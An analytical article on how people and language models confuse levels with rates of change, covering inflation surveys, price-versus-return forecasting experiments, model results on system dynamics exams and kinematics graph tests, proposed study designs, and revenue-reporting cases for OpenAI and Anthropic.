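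Jared Bernstein, an economist in President Biden's White House, illustrates this with potato chips in *Inflation vs. the Price Level, Part 1*, on the blog econjared. A 16-ounce bag cost around $4.50 for years before the pandemic, then jumped to $5 and later to $6.50. The price rose by 42% from late 2019 to late 2024, but didn't rise at all in the last of those years. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could be content with zero inflation, while shoppers were still paying about $2 more than they used to. Jerome Powell, as the Fed's chair, told reporters that people were "not wrong to be unhappy" about this. In Bernstein's view, people have a sense of what things ought to cost, and they take a while to update it even when prices are stable.

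Lost buying power gives people a further reason to complain. For *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, Stantcheva (2024) surveyed about 2,000 Americans between December 2023 and January 2024, when inflation was already well below its peak. The main reason they gave for disliking inflation was that their wages hadn't kept up with prices. If a worker had received a 5% raise in each of the two years in the British headline, their wages would have risen by 10.25% in total while prices rose by 16.8%, so they could buy 5.6% less than at the start. Part of that loss would have come in the second year, so the worker would have been right to say that things were still getting worse even though inflation was falling.

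Stantcheva also asked respondents to do inflation calculations. Given a price and an inflation rate, 85% correctly worked out the price a year later, and given two prices, 82% worked out the rate. These questions supplied all the numbers needed to convert between levels and rates. The British survey respondents went wrong on a different task, which was interpreting a change in the rate.

When Stantcheva asked people to define inflation in their own words, 44% gave answers that were more or less incorrect. Some were about who was to blame. Others, such as "Over priced everything", described a high level of prices. People who use the word this way will naturally deny that inflation has gone down, and they may well be right that prices haven't. An economist who argues with them is likely to mean the rate at which prices are rising.

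The US politics blog Outside the Beltway makes a similar defence of the public in *If Inflation is Down, Why Are Prices Up?* It discusses a poll in which 74% of people said that inflation had moved in the wrong direction, although it was lower than a year before. The blogger argues that ordinary people answer this question by thinking about which way prices are going, not by comparing two rates, and prices were going up. This is plausible, and it makes the 74% a poor measure of ignorance about the economy. But people who are asked about inflation and answer about prices are still confusing rates with levels, even if their complaint is reasonable.

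To tell confusion from dislike, a survey needs a question that the two groups would answer differently.

| Question | Understands, but dislikes high prices | Thinks lower inflation means lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Are you unhappy about prices? | Yes | Probably yes |
| Do you want prices to go back to where they were? | Yes | Probably yes |
| Has inflation moved in the wrong direction? | Yes, if "inflation" is taken to mean prices | Yes, if the shops have become more expensive |
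| Inflation has fallen from 10.1% to 6.1% in a year. Does a basket that cost £110 a year ago now cost more or less? | More | Less |

Only the question about the basket separates them. The British surveys asked questions of that type, so dislike of high prices can't explain their results. If anything, that dislike would make people less likely to say that prices have fallen. The objection is much stronger against polls about whether inflation is improving or whether the government is handling it well.

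A survey can also ask about wishes and beliefs separately. The pollster Civiqs did this in December 2023 for a US political site, with results described in Daily Kos' *New Civiqs poll Americans say inflation won't be solved until prices drop* (2023). The most common view was that inflation wouldn't be solved until prices dropped back to where they were a few years earlier. The most common belief about falling inflation was that it means prices go down or stay the same. So many Americans wanted lower prices, and many misunderstood what falling inflation does. A cross-tabulation of the answers would be needed to show how much these two groups overlap.

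*Inflation Conflation*, a preprint posted by political scientists in April 2026, reports experiments on this confusion. Participants saw the same economic trend as either inflation rates or prices, then judged the economy and made hypothetical political choices. The researchers compared answers between people who had seen different versions, and also compared each person's own answers across versions. The abstract describes the effect of the format as potentially "enormous" but gives no figure.

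A difference in answers between the two formats isn't enough to prove that people are confused, although the April abstract treats it as evidence that they are. If inflation runs at 9%, 6% and 3% over three years, a chart of the rate falls steadily, while a chart of prices climbs from 100 to 109, 115.5 and 119. Someone who doesn't connect the two charts will think that one shows an economy recovering and the other an economy in trouble. But someone who understands both could also give a gloomier answer after looking at the price chart, because it draws attention to how much prices have gone up overall.

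The September version, retitled *The Effects of Inflation Information* (2026), orders its argument better. It first reports that many citizens confuse trends in inflation rates with trends in prices. It then reports two large experiments on how people rate the economy and the president, in which the effects depended heavily on whether people saw changes in inflation rates or in prices. Because the paper measures confusion separately, the experiments no longer have to prove that it exists and can show how much the choice of format matters politically, whatever the reason.

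### Asking forecasters for prices or for returns

For investors, a share price is a level, and a return is its growth rate over some period. Anyone who knows the current price can convert one into the other. If a share costs €100, a forecast of €102 next month is a forecast of a 2% return. It therefore shouldn't matter whether a survey asks for a price or a return.

Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, found that people forecast differently when asked for returns instead of prices. They had about 250 students at two German universities forecast seven stock market series, with half giving future prices and half giving future returns. Asking for returns made students extend past trends further, so their forecasts were more optimistic for rising series and more pessimistic for falling ones. It also made them more overconfident, in that they expected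 smaller swings. Both effects were weaker among students with more financial education.

Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016) later ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, that varied both the question and the chart. Some participants saw a line chart of past prices and others a bar chart of past returns, and within each group some forecast a price and others a return. The table gives the effects on the expected return, in percentage points a month.

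| Participants | Asked for a return instead of a price | Shown returns instead of prices |
|---|---|---|
| 179 students, fixed pay | +2.4 | −1.7 |
| 169 students, paid for accuracy | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| 212 finance professionals | +1.1 | Not tested |

These differences are large. The students' charts showed artificial assets that gained or lost an average of 1.4% a month, so the first effect was bigger than the average gain on a rising asset. The effect remained after the researchers dropped answers that contradicted what people had said about the direction, so forgotten minus signs didn't cause it. Both effects came mainly from cases where people saw one kind of chart and had to answer in terms of the other.

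The professionals had 23 years of experience on average, and they forecast the DAX, Germany's main share index, at work with all their usual sources. The form of the question still affected their answers, but their yearly forecasts suggest that it didn't change their view of the market. An extra 1.1 points every month would compound to about 14 points over a year. The professionals who gave yearly returns were only 1.8 points more optimistic than those who gave yearly price levels, and that difference could have been due to chance. They may have just written down a somewhat higher number whenever they had to give a percentage.

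Students who thought more carefully were less affected by the question. The students took a test of seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and the effect of the question was smaller by 0.6 points in one study and 0.9 in the other for each additional puzzle they solved. Skill with numbers made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for puzzle scores.

The two sets of experiments gave different results for falling markets. In 2005, asking for returns lowered forecasts in those markets. In the later studies, it raised forecasts overall, and the past trend made no significant difference. The researchers point out that the earlier experiment used real data and sometimes gave the real names of the assets, but they didn't test whether this explained the difference. The version in the *Journal of Finance* (2019) has the same main result, that people give higher forecasts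 when asked for returns.

Most of these participants didn't make an order error in the strict sense. They understood what they had to forecast, but their answers to two equivalent questions didn't match. A few did make an order error by answering in the units of the chart they had seen. The researchers give the example of someone who is asked for a percentage return and enters a number near 100, the last price. They attributed such answers to skimming the instructions and removed them, which excluded 3.6% of the forecasts in the first study and 2.5% in the second.

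In an experiment described by the Berlin School of Economics, one group forecast average annual growth and another forecast total growth over the same period. The forecasts of total growth were more closely related to whether people owned shares. The two measures are again mathematically equivalent, but people who underestimate compounding won't see growth of 5% a year and growth of 63% over ten years as the same forecast.

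### Forecasts by language models

No published experiment appears to have prompted language models for prices in one condition and returns in the other. The nearest evidence comes from studies that prompted them only for returns.

In September 2026, Guo, Huang and colleagues gave models tools to look up prices and news, and had them forecast returns on large US companies over one to 126 trading days (*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*). GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 each predicted a gain in about 69% to 70% of cases, but only 51% of the shares went up. Their predicted moves were also too small, typically around 40% of the size of the real ones. The results don't show whether asking for returns rather than prices made the models more optimistic, as it did people in the German experiments, because Guo and colleagues never asked for a price directly and instead calculated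 future prices from the return forecasts.

Two other studies also have results only for growth rates, so they don't show whether a model would project a price in the same way. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT gave too much weight to recent performance, as people do, and was too optimistic. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a model a company's recent monthly returns and had it forecast the next one, and the model also extrapolated from the recent returns.

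In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), researchers at the Bank of England, had GPT-3.5 answer the Bank's regular inflation survey as individual British households. Its answers followed those of real households fairly well overall, but the researchers concluded that it lacked "a consistent model of consumer price inflation". This doesn't show that it confused inflation with prices, because they gave it yearly inflation rates for food, energy and other goods and asked how much prices had changed over the past 12 months. It could therefore answer without converting between price levels and rates of change. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

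The German experiment would be easy to repeat with a model. A researcher could give the model the same price history, including the latest price, in many separate conversations, and ask for next month's price in half of them and next month's return in the other half. The conversations would have to be separate because a model that had already given one answer could calculate the other from it. The researcher could then convert the prices into returns and compare the two averages. A gap larger than the normal variation between runs would be a framing effect. Using both rising and falling series would also show whether the model becomes more optimistic in both cases, as people did in the later experiments, or extends the trend it is given, as the students did in 2005.

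## Tests of language models on graphs, accumulation and data summaries

Questions with known answers are better than forecasts for testing whether a model can tell a level from a rate. Researchers have given language models questions about stocks and flows, graphs of motion and series of data, and the best recent models get most of them right. Their wrong answers are hard to interpret, because a model can lose marks without confusing a level with a rate, by misreading a picture or answering in the wrong format.

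### A graduate exam in system dynamics

The bathtub and department store tasks come from system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and the feedback between them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek the fall 2024 midterm and final from a graduate course of 28 students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Each model received a PDF of the questions and a one-line instruction to answer them, and the course instructor marked the answers as if a student had written them. The table gives percentages of the available marks.

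| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm question on drawing stocks and rates | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |
| Midterm question on how a stock can behave | 75 | 100 | 45 | 68 |
| Whole midterm | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
| Whole final | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Course grade | 76 | 76 | 63 | 64 |

The drawing question resembles the bathtub tasks. In one part, students see graphs of an inflow and an outflow and draw the level of the stock. In the other, they see a graph of the stock's level and draw its net rate of change. The class found this the easiest question on the midterm, but it was the only one on which all three models scored below the class average.

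The models lost marks partly because they described the curve in words instead of drawing it, though Çetiner and colleagues found most of those descriptions conceptually reasonable. DeepSeek's score of 13%, or two points out of 15, is therefore not clear evidence of severe stock-flow failure. The published marks don't show whether it lost the other 13 points for a wrong curve or a missing one. The flows were also pictures inside a PDF, so if the software around a model passed on only the text, the model never received them. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

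Models could answer another midterm question in words, which makes it better evidence. It concerns a stock S with an inflow and an outflow that are both proportional to S, plus a second outflow that is constant. Students have to list the ways the stock can behave. If the inflow is aS and the outflows are bS and c, the net rate of change is

S′ = (a − b)S − c

When a equals b, the stock falls by c in every period. When a is larger than b, whether the stock rises or falls depends on its starting level. For example, if a − b is 0.05 and c is 10, a stock of 200 stays constant. A stock of 300 gains 5 in the first period and more in each later one, while a stock of 100 loses 5 and then more each time. A student who forgets that the starting level matters will find only some of these paths. Gemini 3 got full marks on this question and ChatGPT 5.2 scored above the class average, but DeepSeek scored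 well below it.

Each model sat each exam only once, so nobody knows how much its marks would vary on a second attempt. On the midterm, ChatGPT 5.2 would have ranked 11th and Gemini 3 would have ranked 13th among 31 examinees, including the models. Çetiner and colleagues say they need results from more exams before they can test such differences for statistical significance. The second question on the final is about delays, according to their appendix, and only the last of its four parts requires a plot. It therefore doesn't count as a repeat of the midterm result, although they describe it as another question about drawing a stock from its flows.

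### Steering a production line

Strohhecker and Leyer (2026), in *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, came closer to a direct test of stock-flow failure. People and ChatGPT agents played a production manager for 25 simulated days. Each day they set how much work entered a process with two stocks, aiming to match its output to a target rate. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's law.

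Under Little's law, the amount of work in a steady process equals the output rate multiplied by the time each unit spends inside. If units take four days and the target is 10 a day, the process has to hold 40 units. A manager who starts with 20 needs to put in more than 10 a day for a while. Setting the input equal to the target rate ignores the need to build up the stock. Most of the MIT students made a similar mistake when they drew production rising to the new order rate and stopping there.

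The agents may have made that mistake, or they may have reacted too late to delays. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) contain only an abstract of this pilot study, without scores or a breakdown of errors. A log of the agents' daily decisions could distinguish between the two explanations, because an agent that ignores the stock would hold its input near the target even when the process is clearly short of work.

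Apart from this pilot, there seems to be no published test of stock-flow failure in language models. The department store task would be easy to give to a model, but the original graph and its answers have been in print for more than twenty years. A model might therefore repeat from its training data that the store is fullest at minute 13, without working it out from the graph.

### Height, slope and area in graphs of motion

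Physics teachers have a standard test for whether students confuse a quantity with its rate of change. The Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K) has 26 multiple-choice questions about graphs of position, velocity and acceleration. If position is the level, velocity is its rate of change and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. On a velocity graph, for example, the height of the line gives the velocity, its slope gives the acceleration, and the area under it gives the change in position.

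Students often confuse the height of a line with its slope. On a graph of position against time, the car with the higher line is further along the road and the car with the steeper line is faster, but some students choose the higher line when asked which car is faster. This is an order error in the strict sense, and a reader makes the same error by looking at a chart of two countries' prices and saying that the country with the higher line has higher inflation.

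In one TUG-K question, students have to find how far an elevator travels in three seconds as it speeds up steadily from rest to 4 metres a second. The answer is the area of a triangle under the velocity-time graph, and the wrong options match particular mistakes.

| Option | Calculation that gives it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 3 ÷ 4 | Slope, calculated upside down |
| 1.33 m | 4 ÷ 3 | Slope, which is the acceleration |
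| 4.0 m | Height at three seconds | Velocity taken for distance |
| 6.0 m | ½ × 3 × 4 | None |
| 12.0 m | 3 × 4 | Top speed assumed throughout |

The options 1.33 and 4.0 are each the correct value of a quantity of the wrong order. Someone who chooses 12.0 knows that distance is an area but uses the wrong shape. A test like this can count order errors separately from other mistakes if the researchers publish which wrong option each person or model chose. Most studies of chatbots report only the share of correct answers.

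### Misread images and wrong concepts

In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) gave ChatGPT the test soon after it began accepting images in October 2023. They uploaded a screenshot of each question 60 times, in a new chat each time. ChatGPT-4 averaged 41.7%, slightly below the 47% average of 471 students in a high-school-level course. It fell furthest behind the students in finding velocity from a position graph, where it scored 34 points lower. People mistake a graph's height for its slope in this task, so at first sight the result suggests an order error.

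The written explanations suggest that the model had more trouble reading the graphs than reasoning about them. Polverini and Gregorcic read 780 explanations and coded separately whether the model described the graph correctly and whether its physics, mathematics and logic were sound. The reasoning was correct in 69.7% of responses, but the description of the graph was correct in only 30.9%. Among the 453 responses with a wrong final answer, the two codes combined as follows:

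| | Graph described correctly | Graph described wrongly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 20 (4%) | 269 (59%) |
| Reasoning faulty or missing | 47 (10%) | 117 (26%) |

In most of its wrong answers, ChatGPT-4 chose the right method but misread the graph. On the elevator question, for example, it explained the right method every time but gave the right answer 10% of the time. When Polverini and Gregorcic replaced the picture with a description in words, it was right in all 60 attempts. They did this for only one question, though, and their description included the coordinates of each corner, so the model didn't have to read them from the picture.

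Faulty reasoning played a part in at most 36% of the wrong answers. Order errors can account for only some of that, because the code for faulty reasoning also covered incomplete statements, contradictions and any other mistake in physics or mathematics. One question revealed a conceptual problem: seven in ten students got it right, but ChatGPT-4 did so only 5% of the time, even though it described the graph correctly. Its explanation contradicted itself about what a velocity graph looks like when acceleration is constant, which concerns the relation between a rate and the change in that rate.

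The two codes are sometimes hard to tell apart. If a model says that the highest line on a graph is the steepest, an annotator would probably record a misread image, because steepness is part of the graph's shape. But a person who gave the same answer might well have confused height with slope, and the answer alone doesn't show which error occurred. Finding the steepest slope was one of the tasks on which ChatGPT-4 often combined sound reasoning with a wrong description, so some order errors may be counted in the larger category.

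A correct answer doesn't show understanding either. Nearly half of ChatGPT-4's correct answers came with a wrong description of the graph, and 22% came with faulty reasoning. Some of these mistakes didn't affect the answer, and others cancelled each other out.

### Newer models and unpublished questions

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In spring 2024, Polverini and Gregorcic tested eight chatbots on the same questions (*Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, 2024). ChatGPT-4o did best, and the chatbots generally did better on questions that relied on text than on those that relied on pictures. Of three free chatbots they had tested slightly earlier, only Microsoft's Copilot did better than guessing, which gives about 20%. In mid-2025, they compared 15 model configurations (*Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, 2025), and the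 best scored nearly 90%.

| Model | Tested or published | TUG-K score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | October 2023 | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | Mid-2025 | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Mid-2025 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mid-2025 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | 84.2% |
| o3 | Mid-2025 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5 | November 2026 | 84% |

The last row comes from *AI is ready, but are the students?* (2026), in which Stone, Zhang and Utter put each question to GPT-5 60 times. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o3, but the difference doesn't mean much because the prompts differed. In 2025, Polverini and Gregorcic let models reply that none of the options was correct and counted that reply as wrong, while Stone and colleagues asked for an answer with two sentences of reasoning. They also compare GPT-5 with an older model that averaged 43%. They call this model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4.1 in others, but it was presumably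 GPT-4, since GPT-4.1 had scored 73.1% in the 2025 test.

GPT-5 answered 15 of the 26 questions correctly every time, so its overall score implies an average of about 62% on the other 11. On one of those 11 it scored 40%, down from its predecessor's 81.6%. Stone and colleagues attribute the drop to the model misreading graphs in the answer options. They recorded the model's explanations but analysed only the answers, so nobody has yet checked how many of its remaining errors are conceptual. GPT-5 is also an old model by now.

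The TUG-K has been in circulation since 1994, so models may have seen its questions in training. To avoid this, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, used a 21-question physics test that had never been online. They gave each question to three models 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students.

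| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 85–86% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 73% |
| Students | 62% |

Memorised questions therefore can't explain high scores on physics tests in general. But this test covers relative motion, such as how a falling ball looks from a moving train, so we can't use it to learn whether models have memorised answers about slopes and heights.

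GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored close to zero on a few questions despite their high averages, and most of the failures came from misread pictures. When a model was wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, while the students spread their errors over several options. Thirty attempts by one model are therefore much less informative about order errors than answers from thirty students. GPT-5.2 also consistently failed one question because of a technical term, which the researchers confirmed by rewording the question.

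### Questions about time series

Since 2025, researchers have published several benchmarks of questions about data series, the kind of data that business and economic reports deal with. The benchmarks' sample questions involve levels and rates in different ways.

*TS-Skill* (2026) uses language models to write questions from descriptions of data. In one example, a server's processor use climbs from about 20% to about 65%, and the question is whether it shows a long-term upward drift. This is a claim of order 1, but a model that mistook "high" for "rising" would also answer correctly, because by the end the series is both. A series that drifts down from 90% to 65% would reveal this order error, because the model would still say yes when the correct answer is no.

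A more exact prompt in *Chat-TS* (2025) asks for the rate of change between the first and last values. One sample answer is −26.79 per time unit and another is 2.27. If both refer to the same series, at least one has the direction wrong. That could easily be a reading or arithmetic error, since a model that confused the rate with the level would more likely have reported a value from the data.

*Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (2026) includes a question about whether a series of 128 values has no outlier, a sudden spike or a level shift. Answering it requires both the level and its changes, because a spike is two large changes in opposite directions that return the series to its earlier level, while a level shift is one large change that lasts. In the example, Qwen3.8-27B had software tools that located and measured the largest drop, and it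 correctly chose the level shift.

One of those tools also reported a strong downward trend, which could mislead a writer. If monthly sales were 100 for six months and 80 for the next six, a straight line fitted to the twelve values would fall by about 2.5 a month, even though sales dropped only once. A writer who relied on that line to report that "sales are falling" would present a past change in level as a continuing rate of change. *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering* avoids this error by measuring the change in one stage and interpreting it in another, but a single correct example doesn't show how often that works.

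Benchmarks could report separate scores for levels, rates and changes in rates, but they tend to group questions by other features. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), for instance, gives scores for trend, seasonality, noise and local features. A model might score low on trend questions because it confuses a level with a rate, misses a turning point or fails to read the numbers at all.

### What annotators record in models' explanations

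A multiple-choice question requires a model to answer on one specific point. When the model writes a summary instead, it selects which quantities to mention, and someone has to read the text to check whether it confused a level with a rate.

In *From Text to Map; Why Not Vice Versa, and Beyond?*, Eslami Pouya, Firouzian Haji and Foroughi showed three models (OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking) graphs from predator-prey and epidemic simulations and asked them to explain what was happening. System dynamics experts, from graduate students to professors, rated the explanations for accuracy, clarity, comprehensiveness and creativity, giving an average of 3.73 out of 5.

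These ratings are weak evidence about order errors. The experts had no list of correct statements to check against, so an explanation that confused the number of infected people with the number of new infections might or might not have lost a point for accuracy. Clarity had its own criterion, so an explanation could earn credit for clear writing even if it contained this error. Both simulations are textbook models, so the AI models may have recognised them from the shape of the curves and explained them from memory.

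The coding schemes in the physics studies are stricter. Tufino and colleagues marked every response separately on its description of the picture, its physics, and whether its final answer followed from its explanation. The last mark, which they call coordination, detects when a model reasons to one option and then selects another. It doesn't detect equivocation, because the answer still appears to follow from the explanation.

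The firm's customer numbers rose from 210 to 273 while its growth rate fell from 40% to 30%. A model might sum up that year in one of these ways.

| Sentence | Kind of mistake | Mark it would lose under the three-part scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "The firm ended the year with 237 customers." | Misread number | Description |
| "Growth fell to 30%, so the firm has fewer customers." | Order error | Physics, or in this case economics |
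| "The firm gained 63 customers, which is growth of 23%." | Divided by the wrong year's total | The same |
| "The firm gained 63 customers, so it shrank." | Conclusion contradicts the evidence | Coordination, or perhaps reasoning |

The order error and the wrong division end up in the same category. A scheme that recorded only wrong numbers and wrong directions would not isolate order errors either, because it would group "fewer customers" with every other wrong direction, including those from a misread chart. None of the schemes in these studies counts order errors separately.

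To count these errors, an annotator could also note the order of each claim and the order of the evidence the writer gives for it. The sentence about fewer customers claims a change in the level, which has order 1, and supports it with a change in the growth rate, which has order 2. When the two orders differ, the annotator checks whether the text supplies the bridging premise. If the conclusion depends on that premise and the text doesn't supply it, the claim counts as an order error. Writers who move correctly from one order to another therefore get credit for doing so.

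### What a direct measurement needs

A study of how often language models make order errors would have to separate confusion about levels and rates from trouble reading charts. The simplest way is to supply the figures as text. Researchers interested in charts could add a version with a picture and a plain reading question, such as "How many members were there at the end of 2025?" Sterman's questions about people entering and leaving the store also check whether the respondent can read the chart. If a model fails the reading question, its other answers about the chart can't show whether it confuses levels and rates. The study should also accept answers in words or numbers, so that models don't lose marks for not drawing.

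Questions about levels and questions about rates need to describe the same situation. If one is about a bank account and the other is about inflation, a difference in scores may come from the subject. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (Zammel, Soares and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about models that grade graphs, includes a good pair of exercises. A car goes forward, stops for a few seconds and goes backward, and students draw its position in one exercise and its velocity in the other. The position graph rises, stays flat and then falls. The velocity graph is above zero, at zero and then below zero. Since the car's motion is the same in both exercises, a student who draws the same line twice has confused the level with the rate.

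Tests need new data, because published questions may be in a model's training material. Researchers can easily invent series and vary the numbers, the direction and the setting. Many different questions are more useful than many repeats of a few, because models repeat their own mistakes so consistently. If a model makes no order errors on 300 independent questions, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate of order errors on such questions is below about 1%. Asking ten questions 30 times each would not justify that confidence.

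An error rate for written summaries also can't be interpreted unless the researchers state the denominator. For example, annotators might find 12 order errors, each in a different text, in 200 summaries that contain 1,500 claims about trends. In 300 of those claims, the writer draws a conclusion about one order from evidence about another. The error rate is 6% if the researchers divide by the number of summaries, 0.8% if they divide by all the trend claims, and 4% if they divide by only those 300 claims.

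| Errors divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| Summaries | 6% |
| Claims about trends | 0.8% |
| Claims that move from one order to another | 4% |

All three figures are correct. The first is useful to an editor who wants to know how many reports need fixing. The last best measures the model's ability, because a model that only repeats the numbers cannot make the error and would score well on the other two.

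Two annotators should code each text independently. When Polverini and Gregorcic did this for ChatGPT-4, they agreed on 98.6% of the codes for its descriptions of graphs and 92.2% of those for its reasoning, which they found harder to judge. Order errors are probably harder still. They may also be rare, which would make percentage agreement misleading. If each annotator flagged 2% of the claims at random, they would still agree on about 96% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. Polverini and Gregorcic report a kappa of 0.97 for descriptions and 0.81 for reasoning.

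People should answer the same questions as the models. Without their answers, a model's error rate of 20% could mean that the model is confused or that the question is badly worded, and the department store results show how much wording can matter. The conditions should also be as similar as possible. In the study by Tufino and colleagues, a large group of students took the test in Italian, while the models took it in English. For a study of AI-written analysis, the most useful comparison would be with working analysts who have the same figures, time and software.

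A sample item could use an invented bike-share scheme whose membership grew by 60 in 2024, to 670, and by 30 in 2025, to 700. Each person, or each fresh conversation with a model, gets one of four texts and answers two questions with "yes", "no" or "the text doesn't say". Did the scheme have more members at the end of 2025 than a year earlier? Was its net gain in members larger in 2025 than in 2024?

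| Text | More members? | Larger gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme had 670 members at the end of 2024 and 700 at the end of 2025. | Yes | Text doesn't say |
| The scheme's net gain in 2025 was 30 members. | Yes | Text doesn't say |
| The scheme's net gain was 30 members lower in 2025 than in 2024. | Text doesn't say | No |
| The scheme's net gain was 60 members in 2024 and 30 lower in 2025. | Yes | No |

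When the text gives only the drop in the net gain, a model that answers "no" to the question about membership has mistaken a smaller gain for a smaller total. The last text adds the missing fact, the gain in 2024, so a model that still answers "no" has either confused the rate with the level or failed to subtract 30 from 60. When the text gives only the two membership totals, a model that answers "yes" to the question about the gain has mistaken a higher level for a higher rate.

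A model that tends to answer "no" whenever the word "lower" appears would seem to confuse levels with rates of change on this item, even if it doesn't. The study therefore needs a mirror version, in which the scheme loses 60 members in 2024 and 30 in 2025. Its net gain rises by 30, from −60 to −30, but its membership still falls in 2025. A model that confuses levels with rates of change should now say that membership went up.

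## Worked cases from economic reporting and AI forecasting

Unlike an invented example such as the bike-share scheme, news reports and forecasts usually omit some of the figures a reader needs, and they often put figures for different periods side by side. The cases below, on OpenAI's revenue, data centres, US productivity and the speed of AI progress, show how a reader can reach a badly wrong conclusion from accurate figures, and which bridging premise would prevent it. They can't show how common the error is, because anyone looking for cases picks ambiguous statements over clear ones.

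### OpenAI's revenue

The *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) repeated these figures in *Fortune*.

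Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the revenue from a short period scaled up to 12 months, so it is a flow. A flat run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion still comes in every month. As with GDP, though, people treat revenue as the level and talk about its growth.

On that convention, the claim in the *Fortune* headline is of order 2, because it says that the growth rate has stopped changing. The reported fact is of order 1, because revenue itself has stopped growing. Revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If the growth rate had stayed there, the run rate would have reached about $65 billion by the end of November. Instead, the growth rate fell to about zero. A growth rate stuck at zero is also stagnant, so the headline is defensible, and Forlini gives the $50 billion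 figure near the top of the article. But someone who read only the headline could easily think that OpenAI was still growing as fast as before.

OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing". The table sets that reply beside the other claims.

| Claim | Period | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue is about $50 billion | End of November | 0 |
| Annualised revenue is roughly unchanged | October and November | 1 |
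| Revenue rose by almost 50% | Second quarter to third | 1 |
| Revenue almost tripled | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1 |
| Annualised revenue from businesses doubled | Third quarter | 1, for part of revenue |
| The company is "rapidly growing" | Not given | 1 |
| The growth rate is stagnating | Not given | 2 |

All the dated claims can be true at once. "Rapidly growing" is true of the year to September but not of total revenue since then. OpenAI cited the doubling of its business revenue as support, but that figure covers only part of the company and stops just as the flat period begins. An opponent in a debate could ask which revenue and which months OpenAI meant.

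A flat run rate also doesn't mean that OpenAI's next quarterly results will be flat. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter but ended September at a pace of $12.5 billion a quarter. If it holds that pace, fourth-quarter revenue will be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue, even though monthly sales won't have risen since September. Inferring quarterly growth from the run rate therefore requires knowing the average level during the earlier quarter. This calculation assumes that the run rate is a month's revenue multiplied by 12, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

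People also confuse a run rate with a year's revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes annualised revenue as "an estimate of how much money it will earn over a year". That is right only if the current pace lasts all year. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion after growth of 18%, so first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion. If revenue were $10 billion in the third quarter and $12.5 billion in the fourth, annualised revenue in the fourth quarter would be $50 billion, but OpenAI would take in only about $35 billion in 2026.

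Landymore came closer to an actual order error in December, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The article describes annualised revenue as "about the same as two months ago", but two paragraphs later says "even these optimistic projections are declining". None of the article's figures shows a decline. On the plainest reading, Landymore reported a fall in the growth rate as a fall in revenue. But the run rate was also below the company's target, and "declining" may have been a careless word for that shortfall.

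OpenAI's cash is a clearer example of a stock and its flows. The company expects to use up $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Without new funding, its cash would still shrink by $40 billion next year, but a reader could take the smaller figure to mean that its finances will recover.

### Slower growth and a wider gap

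Dina also reports that revenue growth at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, while OpenAI's growth sped up. These growth rates alone don't show whether OpenAI is catching up. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are calculated from the reported third-quarter revenues and growth rates.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
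|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's growth rate | | 18% | 49% |
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's growth rate | | 144% | 47% |
| Anthropic's lead | −1.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

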